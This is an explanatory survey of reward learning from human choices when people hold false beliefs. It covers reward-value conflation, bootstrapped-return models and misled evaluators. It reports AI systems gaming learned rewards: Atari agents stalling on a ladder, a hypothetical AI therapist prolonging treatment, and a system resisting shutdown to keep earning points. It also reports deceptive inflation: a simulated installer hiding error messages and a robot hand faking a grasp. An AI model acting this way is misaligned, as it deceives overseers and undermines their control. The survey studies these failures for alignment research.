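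When the learner knows the form of a person's mistake, it can infer a lot from the mistake about what the person wants. *Human irrationality* reports a simulation of drivers who care about speed to one of four degrees. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between two cars however much they care about speed. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead do the same unless speed matters a lot to them, in which case they leave the road to overtake. The researchers scored the learner by log loss, which is lower when the learner gives the true setting a higher probability. Guessing evenly among the four settings scores 1.386. The learner scored only slightly better, 1.383, after watching the far-sighted drivers, but it scored 0.690 after watching the short-sighted ones, which is about as good as narrowing four possibilities to two.

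In the same researchers' small random environments, the most informative simulated people were optimists, who had false beliefs about the dynamics and overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The next most informative treated all possible outcomes as almost equally likely. The researchers gave the learner the correct planner, so these results are consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong. Giving the learner only the type of mistake, without its strength, was often still better than assuming noisy rationality.

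### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* contains one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one on this question.

The discouraging theorem covers actions that vary continuously, like how hard to press a pedal. For any model of human behaviour and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to infer whether she prefers low or high numbers. She prefers low ones but greatly overrates a tiny range around 1, so she picks 1 and the learner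 infers the opposite of the truth. The range can be so narrow that the model is almost perfect overall. The researchers consider such cases unlikely, because the person's error has to fall exactly on the actions that the learner happened to observe.

The encouraging theorem gives an upper limit:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real choices, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c describes how sharply the data favour one reward over its neighbours. For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, D also has a limit:

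D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ measures how far her beliefs are from the dynamics in the model. So as the learner's account of her beliefs improves, the worst case improves in proportion.

The limit is very loose. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on D is 400Δ. If someone believes an outcome has a 60.5% chance when the true chance is 60%, Δ is 0.01, so the limit is 4. The patient's mistake is far larger and moves her from taking tablets 27% of the time to 88%, but it gives a D of only about 0.8.

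The theorem also requires that a single reward fit the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong describe. It further requires log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become attractive again. Many simulated biases satisfied this condition, but the researchers found a simple three-by-three grid that doesn't. Moving up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the limit when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. The limit also doesn't cover how well a system trained on the reward will behave, since a new environment can magnify a small error.

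The same study includes data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer where the players were aiming to land. They started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually blended in the imitation. The inferred landing site became more accurate with each step. However, the researchers already had the imitation, whereas in practice a learner would have to find a good model of the players.

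### Finding out what the person believes

A learner can infer a person's beliefs by watching her pursue something whose value the learner already knows. Suppose a pharmacist offers the patient a ticket worth 10 points if a stranger with a cold is well by Friday. The patient would give up 9 points for the ticket if the stranger takes antibiotics, but only 6 if the stranger rests. The prize is the same in both cases, so the difference shows that she thinks antibiotics raise the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. Together with her choices about her own treatment, this implies that she values her own recovery at 10 points. The method works only if she thinks antibiotics help strangers as much as they help her.

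Reddy and colleagues also infer beliefs before rewards. Their algorithm takes a person's actions on tasks with known rewards and finds the dynamics under which those actions would have been close to optimal. It then uses these believed dynamics to infer her reward on a new task. It needs several known tasks, because on a single task a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour. It must also be given the real dynamics, and it assumes that her beliefs stay the same and that she acts nearly optimally given them. In simulation, a rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their algorithm. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

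The researchers also tested the first half of the method, estimating people's beliefs, on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The algorithm inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then adjusted each command to produce the movement the player seemed to expect. Players' agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and they crashed less often. This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but the researchers tested the second half, inferring an unknown reward, only in simulation.

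Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate people's beliefs and wants together from their ratings of a robot. A learner that ignores false beliefs can misjudge what people want. Suppose a customer wants her parcel quickly, and a robot can deliver it across the grass in four minutes or along the pavement in six. The robot's small wheels make her think the grass would take eight minutes, so she rates the pavement route higher. A learner that assumes she knows the real times would conclude that she likes to wait.

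Gong and Zhang ran a simulation and a user study in which a robot's appearance misled people about it. Their method recovered people's true preferences, while earlier methods "could have misinterpreted them completely". The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that people rate a robot according to what they want and what they believe about it, and by assigning prior probabilities to those wants and beliefs. It could not represent a customer who deliberately gives high ratings to what she dislikes.

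A learner could watch how one person behaves in many environments instead of assuming in advance what type of mistake she makes. If a player avoids edges only where she sees frost, she is probably worried about slipping. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn biases from behaviour across many grids. The method assumes that a person plans the same way in every grid. According to the sensitivity study, the researchers concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

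Asking people what they believe is more direct, but the result depends on how accurately they answer. If the patient says that the tablets raise her chances from 60% to 90%, the equation above gives recovery a value of 10 points. If she is embarrassed and says 70% instead of 90%, it gives 30, so a modest understatement triples the inferred value. This method also requires knowing which belief to ask about. Other papers build particular beliefs into the human model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) models what evaluators think an AI did, and the bootstrapped-return model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) allows people to be wrong about what follows the part of a plan that they see.

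If the learner corrects the belief before asking for a choice, it may not need to estimate the belief. Suppose the patient reads the results of the antibiotic trials and accepts them. She then chooses tablets 27% of the time, and a standard method correctly infers that she counts them as a loss of 1 point. This works only if the facts are right and she chooses for herself rather than giving the answer she thinks the experimenter wants.

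Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested related ways of getting people to compare clips as the learning algorithm assumes they do, without changing what they valued. Showing participants a calculated score for each clip worked well, but in practice nobody could calculate the scores without already knowing the reward. Training participants also worked, though they no longer followed one of the preference models when they moved to a new task. The researchers suspect that fatigue was the cause. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings. Facts about antibiotics are easier to provide than these scores in one respect, because a doctor can explain them without knowing what the patient wants.

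### Reasons alongside choices

A comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information, and a short reason can add a lot. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on pairs of clips in which a simulated robot arm handled one of two cubes. In the preferred clip, the arm always handled the larger cube. In the picking task, the larger cube was also always red, so the comparisons couldn't show whether size or colour mattered.

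The method turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the model's internal representation of the clips. Training pushes the model to explain each choice by how the clips differ along that direction, and to score the clips equally on everything else.

The researchers then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a model trained on two tasks chose the right clip 60% of the time without reasons and 82% with them. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy was still 78.3%. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised it to 86.7%. But in a version with four tasks, accuracy on pulling the cube was lower with reasons (86.0%) than without (90.7%).

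Hwang and colleagues used reasons that were written by a program and always true, and they say that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. People's reasons can also contain their false beliefs. If the patient says that she chose the tablets "to get better sooner", the learner can infer that she wants to recover. If she says "because antibiotics kill the cold virus", the learner may learn to reward any answer that claims a treatment will kill the virus.

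### When the mistake is the machine's

The model in the cube experiment confused colour with size because the two always went together, although nobody in the experiment had a false belief. The forum post *Problems with learning values from observation* describes the same kind of error with an imaginary brain chemical called Utopamine. In its example, people's happiness depends only on their Utopamine level, and they smile only when that level is above 3 parts per million. A machine that observes people's Utopamine levels, smiles and reported happiness may infer that smiling partly causes happiness.

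For instance, suppose four people have concentrations of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and each person's happiness equals their concentration. The two who smile average 4.5 in happiness, and the two who don't average 1.5. A machine that attributes the 3-point gap to smiling might try to make people smile, which would not make them happier.

The people in this example report their happiness correctly, so correcting their beliefs would change nothing. The machine needs better data, and a commenter on the post points out that random variation can provide it. If two people with a concentration of 5 are equally happy but only one is smiling, smiling isn't the cause of their happiness. If the concentration completely determines who smiles, no such pair will appear, and the machine may have to experiment by getting people to smile. The post describes this as a concern, because developers may not want to let a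 machine experiment on people when it doesn't yet share their values.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind researcher Dragan (2024) recommends that machines maintain a range of possible rewards instead of settling on one. Such a machine would treat smiling as only a possible cause of happiness. Dragan notes that this handles accidental correlations, but that systematically biased feedback still leads to wrong conclusions.

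Better knowledge of the world can make the second problem worse. If the learner shared the patient's false belief that antibiotics cure colds, it would expect the tablets to add 3 points through recovery. Because she acts as if they add only 2, it would correctly infer that she counts the tablets themselves as a loss of 1, though it would still give her the wrong treatment. If it then learned from the trials that antibiotics don't cure colds, but assumed that she knew this too, it would wrongly conclude that she likes taking them.

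## Means rewarded as if they were ends

The patient with a cold takes tablets only to get well, so a learned reward that gives points for taking them treats a means as an end. This can also happen when a person's beliefs are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

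### Reward and value

A state's value includes both its own reward and the reward a person expects to follow. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference between reward and value with a chess player who cares only about the result. The player's reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward in itself, but it raises the value of the position because it makes a win more likely.

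Suppose the player compares two short clips from the middle of a game and prefers the one in which a queen is captured. Most reward learning, including the method of Christiano and colleagues, assumes that people compare clips by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Neither clip contains a win, so the learner can fit the choice only by giving points for capturing queens. A program trained on that reward might take a queen when it could have given checkmate.

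### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues call this error *conflation* of reward and value, and define it with the equation

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

In this equation, r is the true reward, r̂ is the learned reward, and V* is the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the learned reward is just V*. The equation includes a positive constant c and a constant k because the agent acts forever and is judged by its average reward per step. Multiplying all rewards by c, or adding k to all of them, doesn't change which policy has the best average.

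The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the goal it always returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the best policy is to keep moving. An average cycle lasts 102 steps (100 in the common state and one in each of the others) and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. In general, the average reward per step under this policy is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1.

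| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cycling | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on this reward goes to the intermediate state and stays there, which gives it the lowest possible average true reward. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state, not just 1, has the same effect.

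Even slight conflation can trap the agent. The intermediate state's value is 18.6 points higher than the common state's because the goal is one step away. A blend of 90% true reward and 10% value therefore gives the intermediate state 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 1 point, as in the table. With these numbers, any blend with more than about 6% value traps the agent.

The first of the paper's three theorems generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses generous margins, requiring M above 900 and ε below 1/30 for 10% conflation, though the agent in the table is already trapped at M = 20.

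The second theorem describes how conflation can arise. Suppose people compare single steps that start from the same state, and prefer the step that leads to the state with the higher value, but the learner assumes they are comparing the states' rewards. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, it learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant, so β = 1.

According to the third theorem, a reward learned in this way traps the agent in the three-state example whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/100, the threshold is just over 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the agent fails in nearly every case where it should pursue the goal. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the learner ends up with a mixture of reward and value.

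### Evidence from arcade games

The example is fragile because the agent can't visit the high-reward state often and can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. Marklund and colleagues point to the same two features in Atari games on which Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. Completing it ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for finishing only once. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows that the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder.

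In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without making an arrest. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that the learned reward function also rewarded near misses. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate error.

Agents can also fail to finish a task for reasons other than conflation. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that comparisons scored by partial return can't distinguish a reward of −1 for every step from a reward of +1. In a task that ends at a goal, an agent that gains a point per step will avoid the goal. But a constant bonus would make every place equally attractive, so it doesn't explain why the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* chose the top of the ladder. Conflation explains that choice, although Marklund and colleagues did not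 measure the degree of conflation in either game.

The other cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. If the learned reward gives points for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist gets the most points by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. In another, people want an AI system to shut down. If the system gets points for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

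Marklund and colleagues warn that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They proved the first theorem only for the three-state example, but they expect similar failures in more complex environments with the same two features.

### What a false belief adds

In the three-state example, the person correctly believes that the intermediate state leads to the goal. Suppose she is wrong, and the intermediate state only leads back to the common state. She still expects the goal to follow, so she makes the same comparisons and the learner infers the same reward. The proof of the second theorem covers this case because it works for any value function the person has in mind.

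The false belief makes the failure harder to repair. When she was right, a developer could have restored the 0.19 points per step by forcing the agent to keep moving. Now an agent that keeps moving never reaches the goal and loses 1 point about every 101 steps, so it would do better to stay in the common state.

The same is true of the tablets. Suppose the patient has a bacterial infection, and antibiotics really do raise her chance of recovery from 60% to 90%. Her choices give the tablets a learned reward of +2, and the first course is good for her. Once she is well, she no longer needs the tablets, but another course still earns the system 2 points. A limit of one course per illness would prevent that. But if she has a cold, even the first course does her no good and loses her 1 point.

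### When rewarding progress does no harm

A program learns slowly if all its reward comes at the end, so developers often reward progress too, which they call *reward shaping*. But the program can collect the reward for progress repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a program that steered a bicycle for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found that developers can safely reward progress by adding points when the program moves to a more valuable state and subtracting them when it moves back, so that a trip that returns to its starting point earns no net points.

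Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that people's comparisons often produce a reward of this safer kind. In their account, people judge how good the agent's decisions are. The *optimal advantage* of an action measures this:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and a worse action has a negative advantage. *Regret* is the advantage with its sign reversed.

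Suppose a learner mistakes advantage for reward in the three-state example. Moving always earns 0, while each step spent in the intermediate state earns −1.19, the −1 for being there minus the 0.19 that the best policy averages. The agent therefore keeps moving, as the person wants. Knox and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards never changes which policies are best.

However, a learner only has estimates of advantage. Knox and colleagues found that errors matter when the best action in some state has an estimated advantage other than 0. The effect then depends on loops, which are sequences of actions that return to the state where they began. If a loop earns even 0.1 points in total, an agent with no time limit does best to repeat it forever. They describe a way to reduce the most harmful errors, and conclude that mistaking advantage for reward then does little damage.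 Their result also requires the person judging decisions to understand correctly what those decisions lead to. For example, someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds will consider taking them for a cold a good decision.

### Scoring a clip by what the person expects next

Marklund and Van Roy propose a remedy in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Their human model scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward within the clip plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

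Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

V is the person's own estimate and may be wrong. The learner fits r and V together from people's choices, then trains the agent on r alone.

They illustrate the model with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Its owner may wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. For example, the robot might be on the second square in a row of eight, with the treasure on the eighth. Each step loses 1 point and the treasure is worth 10. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to the first square. Clip B shows it taking two steps right, to the fourth.

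| Score | Owner knows the row has ends | Owner thinks the row wraps around |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A −1, B −2 | A −1, B −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | A −2, B 0 | A 0, B −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | A 2, B 4 | A 8, B 4 |

An owner who knows that the row has ends knows that the first square is seven steps from the treasure, so its value is 10 − 7 = 3. An owner who thinks the row wraps around believes that the treasure is one step away, so the value is 9. Partial return does not account for this difference and ranks clip A higher for both owners, although the one who knows that the row has ends would surely prefer B. *Cumulative advantage* is the sum of the advantages of the actions in a clip. It gives the same preferences between clips as bootstrapped return here, but leads the learner to a different reward.

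Suppose the learner correctly represents the row as having ends, but the owner thinks it wraps around. With the cumulative advantage model, the learner infers from her choices that moving left from the first square is excellent. That move actually bumps the robot into the wall. Because the learner assumes she knows this, it infers that she wants the robot to bump into the wall. With the bootstrapped model, the learner can instead explain her choices by a high V for the first square and leave the reward for bumping at −1.

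Marklund and Van Roy worked out which learners would recover the right reward from unlimited data, depending on how people really choose:

| People choose by | Partial return learner | Cumulative advantage learner | Bootstrapped return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
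| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner does at least as well as the others in every row. It also works when people choose by partial return, because it can set V to zero. But it fails if people with false beliefs judge the agent's decisions instead of what happens in the clip and where the clip ends.

The human evidence doesn't settle which of these people do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a delivery game in which online workers compared short routes. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and an ordinary stretch of road lost 1. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found the same tendency in people they had not trained to use either score. They also taught other participants to use partial return, then moved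 them to a new game. Those participants' choices fitted partial return less well than the untrained people's choices fitted regret.

These results are good evidence that people look beyond the clip. However, the two clips in each of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' comparisons started in the same place, and in most of their experiments each move always had the same result. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return with correct values then differ only by the value of the starting state, which is the same for both clips, so they predict the same preferences. In one experiment, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random exit, so good decisions could have bad outcomes. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to judge by expected outcomes, but the question significantly shifted their answers towards regret. The researchers had also taught all the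 participants the rules, so the experiments don't show how people with false beliefs choose.

### The alignment theorem and its axioms

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the bootstrapped model can separate a person's goals from her beliefs if her preferences satisfy two axioms. These axioms supply the kind of assumption about people that Mindermann and Armstrong showed a learner needs. The first axiom is that some reward function ranks all possible endless futures, and gambles between them, as the person does. The second is that she has one picture, not necessarily accurate, of how things will continue after a clip. The picture consists of a policy and dynamics, and she prefers one clip over another exactly when she would prefer the future that starts with the first clip and continues as she pictures over the one that starts with the second.

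Given these axioms, the theorem has two parts:

1. Some pair of functions (r, V) predicts all the person's preferences between clips by bootstrapped return.
2. In any pair that does so, r ranks futures as the person does.

Her beliefs affect r only by adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't change the ranking. To guarantee this, the second axiom also requires that, under her beliefs, the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on how the clip ends.

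Many ordinary beliefs break that last condition because people think some results are permanent. For example, a player in the elf game may think a fall ends the game for good. A chess player thinking about a single game also breaks the condition, since a lost game stays lost. Marklund and Van Roy use chess as one illustration of the model, but it satisfies the condition only if a new game always follows. Someone who believes a medical treatment prevents death is also thinking about a permanent result.

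People can also expect different futures after clips that end in the same state. If two cars reach the same junction, one after swerving and the other after driving smoothly, a viewer will probably expect more swerving from the first. The model gives both endings the same V, so the learner has to attribute her worry about future swerving to the swerving in the clip. A clip can also change a viewer's beliefs. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around may change her mind when she sees the robot hit the wall. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are uncertain and learn from what they watch.

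The first axiom is also demanding. It doesn't discount later rewards, so a tiny permanent improvement outweighs any temporary loss. Few people would accept ten years of illness for slightly better health afterwards. The axiom also requires reward to depend only on the current state and action, but a person may enjoy a joke the first time and not the fifth. A learner could handle this if the state recorded which jokes the person had heard. Van Roy notes that the learner may have to work out what people keep track of, as well as what they want.

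Some violations are harmless. A person who judges a clip only by the rewards it contains breaks the second axiom, because she ignores the future. Marklund and Van Roy handle this case by adding an imaginary state with no reward and assuming she expects every clip to end there. The axiom then holds, and the learner still recovers the right reward for the real states.

### Simulations and the number of comparisons

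To see how much data the method needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. The true reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One knows the walls are solid. The other thinks the robot can pass through them and come out on the opposite side, and so places a high value on the other corners. Both compare random three-step clips, and their choices include some random error.

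The learner recovered nearly the same reward from both simulated people. In a world of 25 squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds each, those comparisons would take one person about 42 hours. The simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

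Learning slowed when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because her expectations then influenced her choices more than the reward in the clips did. They sped it up by showing only pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Both clips in a pair then have the same V, so it cancels out.

When the patient picks tablets over rest, she shows only that she prefers them by 2 points, which would also be true of someone who likes the tablets and expects nothing from them. Suppose she instead compares two complete weeks that both end with her well on Friday, one with tablets and one without. She no longer has to forecast her recovery, so she prefers the week without tablets by 1 point and chooses it 73% of the time. The learner can infer that she dislikes taking the tablets. This works only if she considers the two endings equally good. If she thinks that a cold may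 come back unless she takes antibiotics, her false belief affects the comparison again.

Longer clips also reduce the problem, because they leave less of the future to guess. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) train a policy directly from comparisons, without fitting a reward function. They assume that people score a clip by adding its rewards to their forecast of the value of continuing with the policy they are watching, and that this forecast is wrong by at most ν points. The error in a clip's score is then at most γ^(L−1) ν, where γ is the discount factor and L is the number of steps in the clip. If a forecast is wrong by 3 points, like the patient's, and γ is 0.99, the error is at most about 2.7 points for a 10-step clip and 1.1 for a 100-step clip.

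But people can watch fewer long clips in the same time. When Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the total amount of footage the raters could watch. The researchers simulated the raters and calculated their forecasts from what happened next in each run, so the raters had no false beliefs.

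## Mistakes about what the AI did or can do

In one experiment, people judged videos of an AI trying to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but viewers believed it was holding the ball and approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite this as an early case of feedback that went wrong because people misjudged what an AI had done. The viewers knew what they wanted and understood how hands and balls work. They would presumably have withdrawn their approval if they had learned that the hand was empty, so rewarding the pose goes against their informed preference.

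Suppose the hand grasps the ball in 5 attempts out of 10, while holding the hand in front of the ball fools viewers 8 times out of 10. If viewers approve whatever looks like a grasp, the fake grasp gets 8 approvals and real attempts get 5, so training for approval teaches the fake grasp. Adding a second camera would fix this, but adding more viewers with the same view would not.

### What happened and what the evaluator saw

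Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. Let s be the sequence of events and G(s) its total true reward. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log file. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives each sequence after seeing o. She judges the observation by the reward she expects:

apparent reward of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over every sequence s

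When a human evaluator compares two observations, her choices follow the Boltzmann formula, but with apparent rewards, based on what she believes happened, in place of true ones. A standard learner doesn't model her beliefs, so it assigns the apparent reward to what really happened. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and if the same events always produce the same observations, training favours the policy with the highest average apparent reward.

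The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent reward exceeds the true reward, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when there is no such gap. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent reward are both higher than those of a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true reward. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true reward are both lower than the reference policy's.

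Deceptive inflation means making results look better than they are, whether or not the AI intends to. Overjustification means giving up too much performance to provide the evaluator with accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week and spends the whole hour on last week's work. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

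If training favours a policy that is worse than the truly best one, and the best one doesn't look equally good, the favoured policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof rests on an identity that holds for the averages of any policy:

apparent reward − true reward = overestimation error − underestimation error

The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but does worse, so its apparent performance minus its actual performance is larger. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher than the best policy's, or its underestimation error must be lower. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

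### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. This is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also hide any error messages. The evaluator dislikes that, so a hidden failure is worth −6.

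The evaluator sees only the log. If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log hides a failure. Its apparent reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. The table first gives each policy's average reward for this evaluator when CUDA installs successfully half the time. It then gives the averages for an evaluator who thinks there is a 90% chance that such a log hides a failure, when CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time.

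| | True (50% success) | Apparent (50% suspicion) | True (10% success) | Apparent (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA has an even chance of success, the agent should try it and show any errors, but hiding them looks one point better to the evaluator. Training therefore favours hiding errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. Hiding errors looks better than showing them as long as the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/6, or about 83%. At 5/6, a log that might hide a failure looks as bad to her as an openly reported failure.

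Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. When CUDA installations rarely succeed, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the 90% suspicious evaluator who sees the resulting log is almost certain that the agent hid a failure, so training favours attempting a CUDA installation that will probably fail and leaving any errors visible in the log. The agent loses 3.5 points of true reward to show that it hid nothing, which is overjustification.

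An evaluator's trust in the agent can also cause problems. In a companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python for 1 point and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy is worth 5 points if it installs and −1 if it fails, and a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no message means success, an agent that never tried to install NumPy gets an apparent reward of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. An agent that tries and succeeds half the time gets an average apparent reward of only 2.75, because its failures appear in the log, so training favours skipping the installation.

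The evaluator's 50% guess may have been accurate when she made it, if half of the logs she rated without a CUDA message hid a failure. Training then produces an agent that always hides errors, so every such log from that agent hides a failure, but the learned reward still reflects the old guess. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true rewards would agree on average if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, but they call these conditions unrealistic.

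### When the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs

A learner that knew B could take it into account when interpreting her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that even then, unlimited comparisons may not determine the true reward. Apart from a harmless constant, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the reward function that alters the totals of some sequences by amounts that average to zero under her beliefs about each observation. Lang and colleagues write this set as ker B ∩ im Γ, where im Γ contains all the ways of scoring sequences that some reward function can produce, and ker B contains the scores that average to zero for every observation.

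The CUDA example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces no errors, so the log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden any. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, her ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10 points. A reward function that gives 20 points for success when the agent would have hidden errors, and 0 when it would have shown them, predicts all her choices. With an even chance of success, an agent trained on this function would average 8 points if it hides errors and −1.5 if it shows them.

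The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues tested two versions of each example with simulated evaluators. The standard learner led to the wrong policy in all four versions, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three. It failed in the version with 50% suspicion because of the remaining ambiguity. The theory also predicts ambiguity in one of the three successful versions, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

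When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. Otherwise, even knowing the beliefs may not help. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some reward functions that fit all the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the beliefs would.

### What the labeller thinks the AI can do

Someone who sees everything an agent did can still be wrong about what it will be able to do next. In an example from Dandekar and colleagues, a car can reach its destination quickly along a cliff edge or slowly by a road further from the cliff. A labeller who expects perfect driving prefers the clip of the cliff route. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it can't drive that precisely.

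The regret model of Knox and colleagues scores each decision on the assumption that the agent will act optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal agent with the one the labeller imagines. A clip's score becomes

Σ γ^t A_b(s_t, a_t)

where A_b is the advantage of an action if the agent then behaves as the labeller believes it will. For instance, a safe action leads to 0 points, and a risky one leads to a choice between gaining 10 points and losing 10. A labeller who expects the agent to choose correctly values the risky action at 10. If the trained agent chooses wrongly 60% of the time, the action is really worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The opposite mistake also has a price, because a labeller who underrates a perfect agent will steer it away from 10 points.

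The best belief for a labeller to hold is therefore not always that the agent will be perfect. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal as a belief whose resulting preferences lead to the best policy that training can reach from the available comparisons. If the labeller's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, they prove that

true reward after training ≥ best achievable reward − δ / (1 − γ)

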